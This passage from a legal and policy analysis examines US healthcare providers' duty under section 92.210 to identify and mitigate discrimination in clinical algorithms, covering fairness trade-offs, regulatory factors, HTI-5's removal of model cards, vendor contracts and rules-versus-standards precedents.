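*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It reviews 35 studies, published up to November 2022, of attempts to reduce bias in health care algorithms. Thirty studies reported success, three reported failure and two reported no effect.

This evidence is much weaker than it sounds. All 35 studies used existing records, and none tested a corrected model in a real clinic. Each research team defined success in its own way, and none asked the people affected how large a reduction in bias would matter clinically. The reviewers suspect that journals published successes more readily than failures. Their count is also rough. They list Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost-predicting algorithm under "no effect", although predicting illness instead of cost nearly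 doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked patients.

The results vary somewhat by method. Ten studies changed the data before training, mostly by rebalancing the groups, and nine changed the training, for example by penalising the model for bias. All of these reported success. Seven studies recalibrated a finished model by adjusting its predicted risks to match what happened to patients, and these included two of the three reported failures. With so few studies and no common measure, the results only hint that retraining works better than recalibration.

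Gadhoumi and colleagues found no studies of measures that hospitals take after a tool enters use, such as training staff, human review or monitoring. So the research mostly covers measures that OCR left off its list, with very little on the ones it included. A hospital can still choose staff training, but it should check whether the difference between groups shrinks afterwards, and try something stronger if it doesn't. The same applies to replacing a tool, since Stanford's switch to the race-free kidney equation changed patients' scores but hardly changed their referrals.

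### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

A hospital also has to decide which difference between groups it is trying to shrink. Three measures matter most:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool wrongly flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool misses.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition.

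Suppose a tool checks two groups of 1,000 patients for a condition that affects 20% of Group A (200 people) and 50% of Group B (500 people). It finds 80% of the cases in each group and has a PPV of 80% in both. In Group A it finds 160 cases and raises 40 false alarms among 800 healthy people, so the false positive rate is 5%. In Group B it finds 400 cases and raises 100 false alarms among 500 healthy people, so the rate is 20%. A healthy person in Group B is therefore four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in Group A.

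Making any two of the measures equal pushes the difference into the remaining one.

| Equal in both groups | Unequal measure | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR | 5% | 20% |
| FPR 10%, FNR 20% | PPV | 67% | 89% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR | 20% | 80% |

The reason is a formula that follows from the definitions. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of the group with the condition, then

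$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) is 0.25 for Group A and 1 for Group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate must therefore be four times as high in Group B, unless the tool produces no false positives. La Cava and colleagues stress that training a separate model for each group does not help.

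The formula assumes the recorded prevalence is right. If doctors have been missing the condition in Group A, some of the gap between 20% and 50% comes from errors in the records, and the hospital should correct those errors before it chooses between fairness measures.

### Choosing which errors to accept

La Cava and colleagues invoke the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Paragraph (c) therefore cannot require a hospital to remove every difference between groups, but it can require a defensible choice about which differences to accept. The hospital should base that choice on the harm each kind of error does, and write down its reasons. OCR has not described the duty this way, but it is hard to see what else it could mean when prevalence differs. La Cava and colleagues similarly argue that for tools where missed cases do the most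 damage, reducing missed cases should come first, even if some groups end up with more false alarms.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A tool gives each patient a score, and the hospital decides how high a score must be before the tool flags someone. The tool separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups. A missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, so the last two columns count each false alarm as 1 and each missed case as 10. (The figures assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width among sick and healthy patients.)

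| Rule for flagging patients | Group A: missed, false alarms | Group B: missed, false alarms | Harm, Group A | Harm, Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same score for everyone | 40, 80 | 100, 50 | 480 | 1,050 |
| Separate scores that make PPV 80% in both | 71, 32 | 42, 115 | 742 | 535 |
| Anyone whose risk is above 1 in 11 | 14, 211 | 8, 255 | 351 | 335 |

Using the same score for everyone equalises the false positive and false negative rates, and using separate scores equalises PPV. The risk rule equalises none of these three measures, but it does the least harm to both groups. Its threshold is a risk of 1 in 11 because, under the ten-to-one weighting, the expected harm of flagging a patient at that risk equals the expected harm of not flagging her.

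However, the risk rule flags 1,144 of the 2,000 patients. That would be fine if a flag led to a cheap blood test, but impossible if each flagged patient needed one of a few places with a nurse. If a flag led to a biopsy, false alarms would do more harm and the ten-to-one weighting would be wrong. The hospital's record should therefore explain what a flag leads to, where the weighting came from, which other options the hospital considered, and how each group fared under those options.

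A written record limits a hospital's ability to pick the tool it likes and then choose weights that justify it. Some options can't be justified under any weights. Suppose a hospital used the tool in the top row of the earlier table, with false positive rates of 5% and 20%, and equalised them by raising Group A's rate to 20% without finding any more cases. That would harm Group A and help nobody. OCR can also check whether the hospital wrote its reasons before anyone complained, and whether it weighs the same error in the same way elsewhere. These checks resemble the English courts' requirement that expert opinion have a logical basis.

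But part of the objection remains. In the example, moving from a single score to separate scores reduces harm to Group B by 515 and increases harm to Group A by 262. If the hospital cannot afford the risk rule, it has to choose between a single score and separate scores, and it cannot decide by arithmetic how to weigh one group's harm against the other's. OCR could reject a careless choice or a pretext, but it would struggle to reject a self-serving choice that also had decent reasons.

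### Whether deleting the protected input is enough

Deleting race from a tool is not enough when the bias comes from somewhere else. The cost-predicting algorithm, for example, had no race input to delete. The studies in the 2026 review do not clearly favour deletion either. One of the four that removed protected traits from a model reported no effect, and one of the five that included them reported failure.

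Deletion can also make results worse when a condition really is more common in one group and the tool's other inputs do not capture the reason. In the invented example, a model that cannot tell the groups apart treats them as one population in which 35% have the condition, so it overestimates risk in Group A and underestimates it in Group B. Under the same 1-in-11 rule, missed cases in Group B rise from 8 to 16, and false alarms in Group A rise from 211 to 315. Total harm rises modestly, by about 7% in each group.

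La Cava and colleagues write that disparities in prostate cancer outcomes and emergency department waiting times persist after researchers account for known risk factors. They argue that reducing the harm to a group in such cases may require using the protected trait openly, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

One commenter on the federal rule suggested neutralising a discriminatory input by setting it to the value for the largest group in the tool's training data. A hospital could do this without the vendor's help, for example by entering every patient as white. With the old heart equations, this would have cut the estimated risk of the 65-year-old Black woman in the earlier table from 7.4% to 5.3%, making her less likely to get a statin. That would be an improvement only if the lower estimate is closer to her true risk.

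Before deleting an input, a hospital should compare the tool's performance with and without that input, in each group large enough to test, against an outcome the hospital trusts. The choice of outcome matters because a model that predicts spending might become more accurate if it used race, only because hospitals spend less on Black patients.

Deliberately keeping race in a tool also carries legal risk, because separate thresholds by race explicitly treat patients differently by race. OCR wrote in the Federal Register that hospitals may use tools that address health disparities, so long as this does not amount to prohibited discrimination. That gives hospitals little help in working out what is prohibited. The political climate has also changed. When HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations in July 2026, OCR's director said that the department would not pressure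 hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". A hospital would be wise to look first for a measurable cause of the difference, as the makers of the childbirth calculator did with hypertension.

### The less discriminatory alternative

Disparate-impact law has a useful test for cases where no option is perfect. A claimant first shows that a neutral practice burdens one group more than others. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. The claimant can still win by identifying a "less discriminatory alternative", another practice that would serve the purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. La Cava and colleagues borrow this idea when they write that a provider's checks should ideally lead it to the least discriminatory algorithm among its options.

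The test fits decision tools well because it compares a tool with realistic alternatives rather than with perfect equality. For example, when Obermeyer and colleagues switched from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions, the disparity shrank and the new model still predicted reasonably well. If the purpose was to find sick people, the hospital had a less discriminatory alternative and no obvious reason to reject it.

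A duty to find the least discriminatory alternative is harder to apply when the alternatives are less clear. A developer can build thousands of slightly different models, so the search has no natural end. Someone must also decide how much accuracy is worth giving up to reduce discrimination. Fairness measures can also conflict, since the model with the most equal false positive rates may have the least equal positive predictive values.

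A limited search seems reasonable for a hospital that buys its tools. It could try a few thresholds, ask the vendor for a version that predicts something closer to medical need, look at competing products, and compare these options with using no tool. If one option is clearly better for the disadvantaged group and about as good for everyone else, the hospital should adopt it or record why it can't. It does not have to prove that nothing better exists.

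It is uncertain whether OCR would demand even this much for race since the July 2026 change, although it will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. The HHS announcement does not mention section 92.210, whose paragraph (c) still requires efforts to reduce "the risk of discrimination". A hospital that knew of a better option and ignored it would have trouble defending its efforts as reasonable, whichever theory of discrimination OCR applied.

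### Why OCR treats race more strictly than age

OCR expects more mitigation for some inputs than for others. In the preamble, it called race "highly suspect" as an input and wrote that clinical evidence is more likely to support a purpose for using age. If there is a sound medical reason for a tool to use age, the hospital may not have to change anything.

There are good reasons to treat age and race differently. Age often strongly predicts disease. La Cava and colleagues note that cancer incidence rises 40-fold between the ages of 20 and 60, so a cancer model that ignored age would be nearly useless. Race is a cruder label, and the lung and kidney equations show how a race term can be mistaken for biology for decades. The Age Discrimination Act also allows some distinctions by age, including reasonable ones that a programme needs for its normal operation, while Title VI has no similar exception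 for race.

OCR treats age more leniently only if using it does not result in discrimination. Utah revised its crisis triage plan in 2020 after a complaint that it discriminated by age and disability. A medical reason for using age to estimate whether a patient has a disease does not justify using age to decide whether she deserves treatment.

OCR did not rank sex, disability, colour or national origin. Sex often has a clear medical use, and the 2021 kidney equation still includes it. Disability is harder to judge, because a condition can affect a patient's chances of recovery but can also lead to unfounded assumptions about the patient. A hospital using a triage flowchart like the one OCR criticised would at least need to add an individual assessment of disabled patients.

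The ranking works best as a guide to how much evidence a hospital needs before it keeps an input, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a tool does. For example, a hospital could have justified the cost-predicting algorithm's use of age and sex on medical grounds without helping the Black patients the algorithm passed over.

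## How the duty varies with size, knowledge and control

Section 92.210 applies to a village clinic as well as to a university hospital. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2024) reports that OCR chose not to exempt small organisations. But OCR said it would consider size and resources when judging whether an organisation's efforts were reasonable, so the clinic may be able to meet the duty with much less work than the hospital.

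### OCR's five factors

The January 2025 letter from HHS lists five factors that OCR may weigh when it decides whether a covered entity made reasonable efforts to identify a risk:

- its size and resources
- the information available when it used the tool
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or adapted it
- whether the developer told it about possible discrimination, or it found out that the tool uses a protected trait
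- whether it has a process for evaluating its tools

The 2024 preamble also lists all of these factors except the information available at the time. OCR may consider other factors, and it has not said how much weight each carries. For efforts to mitigate, the letter mentions the context of use, the steps the provider took to understand the risks, the provider's size, and its policies on complaints.

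Most of the factors resemble factors in negligence law, but size works differently. A defendant usually cannot excuse carelessness by showing that it lacked money. Under Hand's test, a small clinic may skip an expensive audit because few patients would benefit, whatever its finances. OCR considers an organization's resources directly, so Hand's test might require a poor hospital with many patients to carry out an audit that OCR would excuse. Medical negligence law is somewhat closer to OCR's approach, because the 2024 restatement compares a provider with similar providers in comparable circumstances.

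Judging hospitals by the information available at the time protects them from hindsight, but it also makes the duty stricter as evidence accumulates, even if the regulation doesn't change.

Using a tool as its developer intended is evidence of care, but not a complete defence in negligence law or under section 92.210. It does not help when the intended use is the problem, as it was with the algorithm that predicted cost. Someone who alters a product usually takes on some of the maker's responsibility for it. But counting every departure from the intended use against the user would discourage useful repairs. A hospital that refits a cost model to predict illness has departed from the developer's design and probably made the model fairer. OCR would do better to ask whether the hospital tested its change.

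A warning from the developer works like the "red flag" in *Gates v. Jensen*. Anyone who receives one can no longer claim that the risk was unforeseeable, and already has the information that an audit would have cost money to find.

The review-process factor resembles the hospital's duty in *Darling* to have a safe system. OCR's examples, which Epstein Becker Green quote from the preamble, include asking the developer for information, reading medical journals, learning from medical associations and analysing complaints. Having a committee is not enough if it reviews nothing, just as the barge owners' perfunctory inspection of their pumps was not enough in *The T. J. Hooper*.

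### Three users of the same model

Suppose a teaching hospital, a rural hospital and an insurer all use the cost-predicting risk model from the opening example to choose patients for care management.

| OCR's factor | Teaching hospital | Rural hospital | Insurer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and resources | Large, with data scientists | 25 beds, no analyst | Large, with data scientists |
| Information available | Published research | Published research | Published research |
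| Use of the model | Retrained it and added an input | As sold | As sold |
| Information from the vendor | Nothing about bias | Nothing about bias | A letter warning of the bias |
| Review process | Tests overall accuracy | None | A committee, which filed the letter |

The teaching hospital retrained the model on its own billing records and added missed appointments as an input. It can no longer rely on the vendor's test results, because they describe a different model. For practical purposes, the hospital is now one of the developers. The new input may have made the bias worse, because patients without a car or paid leave tend to miss more appointments. For tools that covered entities build themselves, the HHS letter suggests that developers document any protected inputs and that staff check whether the output varies with them. Neither step would expose the problem here, since race is not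 an input. But the hospital has the staff and records to compare scores with illness by race, and it was already testing the model's accuracy, so it would struggle to justify leaving out that comparison.

OCR would expect much less of the rural hospital, which changed nothing and heard nothing from the vendor. It could still have looked up published warnings and emailed the vendor to ask what the model predicts. If the answer was "next year's costs", the hospital would have had notice, and could have let nurses add patients with several chronic illnesses to the list. None of this requires an analyst. Having no review process also counts against the hospital, although for one this small the process might just be a list of tools and a named person who checks it twice a year.

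The insurer is in the worst position, even though it used the model exactly as sold and has a committee. It already knew what an audit would have found, so it cannot use the cost of an audit as an excuse. Pointing out that race is not an input would not help it much, since the model probably uses age and the ban in paragraph (a) applies anyway.

If the vendor had sent the same letter to the rural hospital, the hospital's small size might have excused a cheap response, such as no longer using the score to decide who gets a nurse, but it would not have excused doing nothing. On a sensible reading of the factors, size affects how a hospital should respond to a specific warning but not whether it should respond.

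### Less effort where patients may need more

A Black patient whom the model passes over loses as much at the rural hospital as at the teaching hospital, but OCR may decide that only the teaching hospital broke the rule. Mello (2024), in *Antidiscrimination Law Meets Artificial Intelligence*, notes that making users legally responsible raises questions about the rule's fairness. One is whether it is fair to patients. Rural hospitals and community health centres treat many people who are poor, uninsured or far from any other provider. If a provider's duty shrinks with its budget, protection may be weakest at the places that serve the most vulnerable patients.

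Epstein Becker Green make the opposite complaint, objecting to a "double standard" under which bigger and more sophisticated organisations must do far more. This complaint is the weaker of the two, because Hand's test would require more of a large hospital anyway. The hospital exposes more patients to a faulty model and can spread the cost of an audit over all of them.

Holding everyone to the teaching hospital's standard would not obviously help rural patients either. A small hospital might pay for audits with money it would otherwise spend on nurses, or give up a tool that was doing more good than harm. The ban in paragraph (a) applies regardless of a hospital's size, so on paper rural patients have the same right not to suffer discrimination, though it is less likely that anyone will notice when they do.

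OCR estimates that an organisation needs one hour to review all of its tools, which makes it harder to tell what OCR expects of small organisations. A hospital with 60 tools would have one minute for each. The estimate does not define reasonable efforts, but a small hospital under investigation would surely cite it, and OCR would then have to explain why it had estimated one hour for work that it now said should have taken weeks.

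Shared audits are the most promising way to raise protection without raising each hospital's costs much. Suppose a model misses 20% of serious cases among white patients and 30% among Black patients. An audit needs about 290 cases in each group to detect that difference reliably, according to the power formula given earlier. A small hospital that sees 15 such cases a year among its Black patients would need about 19 years to collect them. Twenty similar hospitals using the same model could collect enough in one year by pooling their records.

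Pooling also changes the cost-benefit calculation. The invented clinic in the discussion of Hand's test could reasonably refuse a $40,000 audit that would prevent $6,000 of expected loss, but if ten such clinics split the bill, each would pay $4,000. A clinic that turned down this offer would have a much weaker excuse than one that never had it. (This assumes that the pooled audit costs no more than a single one, which is optimistic, because somebody has to make ten sets of records compatible and protect patients' privacy.)

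A pooled result can hide a fault that affects only one member, for example because that hospital records diagnoses differently, so each hospital would still need a small check of its own. A finding of bias would also give every member legal notice at the same time, which some hospitals may not welcome.

Somebody also has to organise and pay for such audits. La Cava and colleagues call for affordable technical assistance for all health care organisations. They suggest that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, or a similar body convene experts to write a standard implementation guide, which could match the frequency and scope of audits to what an organisation can manage. In June 2026, HHS leaders said the health sector wanted support with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).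 A subsidy seems easiest to justify for hospitals with many vulnerable patients and little money, because OCR's factors require the least of them even though an undetected fault there may do the most harm.

### Whether ignorance pays

Epstein Becker Green open their commentary on the rule by remarking that "ignorance really is bliss", and the wording of section 92.210 gives this some support. Paragraph (c) requires mitigation for each tool "identified in paragraph (b)", so on a literal reading, a hospital that has identified no tools has nothing to mitigate. OCR's factors also seem to favor ignorance, because a hospital that never asks its vendor for information is less likely to receive any. A hospital that looks and finds a problem must pay to fix it, and has created a document that a patient's lawyer may later use.

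The replies are fairly strong as a matter of law. Paragraph (b) itself imposes a duty to search, so a hospital that doesn't look has broken the rule even if nobody has been hurt. A court could also read "identified in paragraph (b)" as covering every tool that reasonable efforts would have identified, which would remove the reward for not looking. The wording of the HHS letter slightly supports the literal reading, because it says covered entities mitigate a risk "after" they identify it, but the letter does not settle the point.

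The "should know" part of OCR's warning-sign test also makes ignorance a poor excuse. OCR thinks a hospital might learn of a risk from federal rulemakings and bulletins, medical journals, professional and insurance associations, AI non-profits and the popular media. Epstein Becker Green call this trigger "incredibly broad". That is hard to reconcile with their remark about bliss, because a broader trigger leaves fewer hospitals able to claim safely that they did not know.

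But "should have known" covers only what a hospital could have found out with reasonable effort. A hospital can find out a lot about an old formula or a well-studied algorithm. For a new commercial model that no outsider has studied, the only evidence of bias may be in the hospital's own records, and paragraph (b) does not clearly require anyone to analyse them. So hospitals still have an incentive not to know, mostly with the newest tools, where an audit would add the most to what is known.

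The law can also forbid ignorance without making it unprofitable. In an invented example, an audit costs $40,000 and has a 25% chance of finding a bias that costs $100,000 to fix. The expected cost of looking is

$$40{,}000 + 0.25 \times 100{,}000 = 65{,}000$$

dollars. If the hospital doesn't look, it pays only if OCR investigates, which would cost it $500,000 in legal fees, penalties and repairs. Looking is then cheaper only if the chance of an investigation is above 13%. At a chance of 2%, ignorance costs $10,000 and the careful hospital is $55,000 worse off. Real hospitals also care about their patients and their reputations, which the example leaves out, but it shows how little a well-drafted duty may achieve by itself if investigations are rare.

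OCR could reduce this incentive by counting a hospital's discovery of bias as evidence of reasonable effort, rather than as an admission, when the hospital acts on it promptly. The factor about review processes already allows this.

### What vendors had to disclose, and what HTI-5 changed

Vendors hold much of the information a hospital needs. In 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs a certification programme for electronic health record software, issued a rule, HTI-1, that made some of it available. From 1 January 2025, AI products that health record vendors distributed had to come with 31 facts called "source attributes", according to *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* from DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute. ONC called the result a model card.

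According to Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026), the facts included the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data, inputs and external validation. They also covered who had built and paid for the tool, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. With a list of inputs, a hospital can answer the question in paragraph (b) almost directly. A description of the training data might have been more useful to the hospital in the opening case, if it revealed that the vendor had trained the model on spending.

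The requirement covered only predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, whether or not the developer had built them, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. A hospital that bought a model separately from a start-up generally could not count on getting the 31 facts, and an insurer's own software was probably outside the programme.

ONC released the HTI-5 final rule on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The table, based mainly on Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), shows how the rule affects these requirements.

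| Requirement | From 28 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Developers of certified software provide source attributes for predictive tools | Removed |
| Developers apply risk management to those tools | Removed |
| Developers keep the attributes and risk practices up to date | Removed |
| Hospitals and insurers make reasonable efforts under section 92.210 | Unchanged |

ONC's December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. One of the revisions ends the model card, as ONC originally proposed. Under HTI-5, vendors may still publish the same facts voluntarily, and they must still disclose them where a contract requires it.

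Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, the compliance burden discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The point about clinicians is probably true, but the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software, as some commenters pointed out. Most commenters opposed removing the cards. Provider groups warned that dropping them would create difficulties for clinicians and weaken trust in AI, as Healthcare Dive reported, and the California Attorney General (2026) wrote to HHS solely about these provisions.

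The burden is harder to assess. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but most of the changes have nothing to do with AI. Some of the work will also move to hospitals. If a vendor spends 200 hours preparing a card for 400 customers (invented figures), removing the card saves the vendor 200 hours, but the customers together spend 2,000 hours if each needs five to get the same facts.

The argument that other rules cover safety is the weakest. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule binds the tools' users, but vendors only if they are covered entities. When OCR gave users their duties in 2024, it was also partly reassured by ONC's disclosure rule. ONC has now justified ending disclosure partly by citing OCR's rule, so each office has relied on the other to deal with the problem.

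Before ONC made its decision, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reported critics' warnings that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency mandate for AI inside certified record systems, which support more than 96% of American hospitals. Small hospitals probably lose the most. The rural hospital's model may well have come with its record software. If so, the card would have answered, for free, questions that the hospital may now struggle to get a vendor to take seriously, whereas the teaching hospital can test the model itself.

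HTI-5 also affects what OCR can reasonably expect. From 2027, a hospital that asked the vendor about a model's inputs and got no reply will have a better excuse for not knowing them, unless the information was on a card it could have read in 2025 or 2026. Hospitals would be wise to save copies of the cards before 28 December.

### Contracts and shared liability

A hospital can replace much of what HTI-5 removed by writing it into the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 facts in the purchase agreement, and again with each model update. Hospitals can adapt the model label DIHI publishes instead of drafting the list themselves, since its licence lets anyone adapt it, even commercially. For an audit, a hospital would also want test results by patient group, prompt notice of any bias the vendor discovers, and the right to export the model's scores and compare them with its own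 records. The right to export scores is the most valuable of these because it lets the hospital check the vendor's claims without seeing inside the model.

Medicare's experience shows how much a customer can learn by keeping such records. In a pilot called WISeR, CMS uses AI vendors to help with prior authorisation in six states. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved about 58% of the rest, which raised the total to 84%. These figures don't compare groups of patients, but an insurer that logged the same decisions by race, sex and age could look for differences.

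The vendors in the pilot also earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care. A buyer that agrees to such terms gives the vendor a reason to deny more requests, and should therefore expect to check the results more closely.

A hospital and its vendor can also share the cost of a failure through an indemnity clause, in which the vendor promises to reimburse the hospital for losses that the model's faults cause. The clause protects the hospital only up to the amount the vendor can pay. The hospital also keeps its legal duty, so OCR can still pursue the hospital, which must then recover its money from the vendor. A badly written indemnity might weaken the hospital's reason to audit, since the vendor would pay for the harm. It would work better if the vendor's promise depended on the hospital carrying out agreed checks.

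Courts in negligence cases can divide responsibility between several careless parties, as the Second Circuit did when it left the owner of the *Anna C* with a third of the damage from the sinking. Section 92.210 has no way to assign a share to a vendor that is not a covered entity. La Cava and colleagues expect hospitals to respond by demanding assurances of nondiscrimination from developers, who would have to set up their own processes to provide them.

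A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party controls. The vendor decides what the model predicts, which records it learns from and when it changes, so the vendor should disclose those choices and answer for them. The user decides whom to score, where to set the threshold and what a score leads to, and is usually the only one who can see how patients fared afterwards. In the example, most of the blame for the rural hospital's biased list would fall on the vendor. The teaching hospital would share the blame because it kept cost as the target when it retrained the model, and the insurer would bear most of the responsibility for any harm after the letter arrived.

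The teaching hospital and the insurer are large enough to bargain for contracts that produce roughly this division. The rural hospital has little bargaining power unless it buys together with others, but it can still decline to use a model if the vendor won't even say what the model predicts.

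## Whether the duty should be spelled out in rules

A rural hospital that wants to comply with section 92.210 cannot tell in advance how much checking OCR would accept. OCR could fix that by publishing a list of required steps, but the hospital might then do only what was on the list, even if its risk model still passed over Black patients.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when somebody decides what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles this in advance. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed or a duty to make "reasonable efforts," a judge or regulator decides after the event.

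Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice mainly as a question of cost. A rule costs more to write, because the regulator has to work out the right answer before any case arises, but a standard costs more to use, because everyone it binds has to predict how a court will apply it and the court then has to decide. Rules therefore make more sense when the same situation comes up often, since the regulator does the work once and thousands of people benefit.

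In a simplified version of the argument, suppose a rule costs W to write, saves each of n hospitals an amount s a year in legal and technical advice, and stays useful for T years. It is worth writing if

$$W < n \times s \times T$$

Say a detailed rule on auditing one type of tool costs $6 million to write and saves 5,000 hospitals $2,000 a year each. It saves $10 million a year, so it pays for itself in about seven months. If vendors replace that type of tool after six months, the rule has saved only $5 million and was not worth writing. If only 100 hospitals use the tool, the rule would take 30 years to pay for itself. (All these figures are invented.)

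The sum leaves out mistakes in the rules themselves. If a rule demands the wrong thing, everyone who follows it does the wrong thing until somebody changes it. The US Supreme Court made this mistake with railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), Justice Cardozo pointed out that a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to his truck. The court limited the earlier ruling and went back to asking what a reasonable driver would do.

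Section 92.210 covers some tools that suit a rule and others that don't. The old kidney equation suited one because thousands of laboratories used the same formula and its replacement was ready. The transplant network's ban was such a rule, and it worked. Language models are a poor fit because one product has many uses and the vendor may change it several times a year. Tests prescribed for one version could easily miss problems in a later one.

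### How "reasonable" security got its content

Data security is the closest precedent, because American companies have long had to keep personal data reasonably safe without a federal statute that says how. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relies on a law that bans unfair and deceptive business practices. From the early 2000s it accused dozens of companies of careless security, and nearly all settled. Each complaint listed the company's failures, such as storing passwords in readable text. Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that lawyers came to read these settlements much as they read court decisions.

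The hotel company Wyndham fought instead. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and it argued that nobody had told it what the law required. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument. The statute already required companies to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security, which is close to Hand's test, and a company that had been hacked twice had little basis for claiming surprise at the third attack. But the court also thought the settlement orders gave little guidance, since they admitted no liability and mostly concerned future conduct, and it found the complaints more helpful.

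This method is attractive for OCR because it costs little to start, can adapt as the technology changes, and makes the standard a bit more definite for everyone else with each published case. But the first companies to face a complaint have the least guidance, a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and no judge checks whether the agency's view of the law is right. If the agency brings few cases, the standard stays about as vague as it was.

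#### LabMD

A court eventually reviewed the FTC's order against LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw the order out. The court assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be an unfair practice. It objected that the order required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" but did not require it to stop doing anything in particular. A company that disobeys such an order faces heavy penalties. If the FTC later said LabMD's programme lacked some feature, and experts disagreed about whether a reasonable programme needed it,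 a judge could not tell from the order whether LabMD had broken it.

The ruling does not make section 92.210 invalid, because a general duty differs from an order against one organisation, and negligence law has long used "reasonable care" as a general duty. But the ruling does suggest that OCR would have to be specific when it told a particular hospital what to fix. OCR could avoid the same objection by ordering the hospital to compare the risk model's scores with patients' illnesses by race every year, rather than to "make reasonable efforts to identify discrimination".

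#### Rite Aid

The FTC's later orders were much more detailed, including its December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over biased software. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, staff followed or confronted innocent customers, and false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian areas. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its errors afterwards.

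The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also listed what the company must do before it uses other automated biometric security systems:

- test the system under conditions close to those in the shops
- measure whether errors differ by traits such as race, sex, age and disability
- repeat the assessment at least once a year
- train the staff who act on the results
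- shut the system down if it cannot control the risks

This is the most concrete federal account of a reasonable search for bias in a decision tool, and most of it would apply to hospitals. Testing under real conditions corresponds to validating a model on the hospital's own patients, and the duty to shut the system down settles a question that OCR's list of mitigation measures leaves open. The account would still need adapting, because an order to measure "accuracy" by race could have missed the bias in the hospital's risk model, which predicted costs quite accurately.

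### What the states have tried

State legislatures have looked for something between a bare standard and a fixed list. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, surveyed 75 state and federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024. It found that the most common method was to regulate a system's outputs, usually through tests or audits. It identified unclear guidance on implementation as a weakness of that method.

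#### Colorado's presumption, and its repeal

The most ambitious attempt to spell out the duty was the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It required anyone who used AI in important decisions about health care, jobs, housing and similar matters to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. It listed steps for doing so, including a risk management programme, an impact assessment at least once a year, and notices to the people affected. In a case brought by the state's attorney general, a user who had taken these steps would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that the user was careless despite taking them.

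The act also gave a defence to companies that discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. Hospitals would then have had less reason to avoid looking for violations for fear of finding them.

The list still left part of the standard undefined, because the risk management programme had to be "reasonable considering" a recognised framework, the organisation's size, the kind of system and the data involved. Reasonable care therefore depended partly on having a reasonable programme, and an organisation still had to guess how much was enough.

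This was never tested in Colorado because the act was replaced before it took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to complaints that the act was too complex and burdensome, and to a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI.

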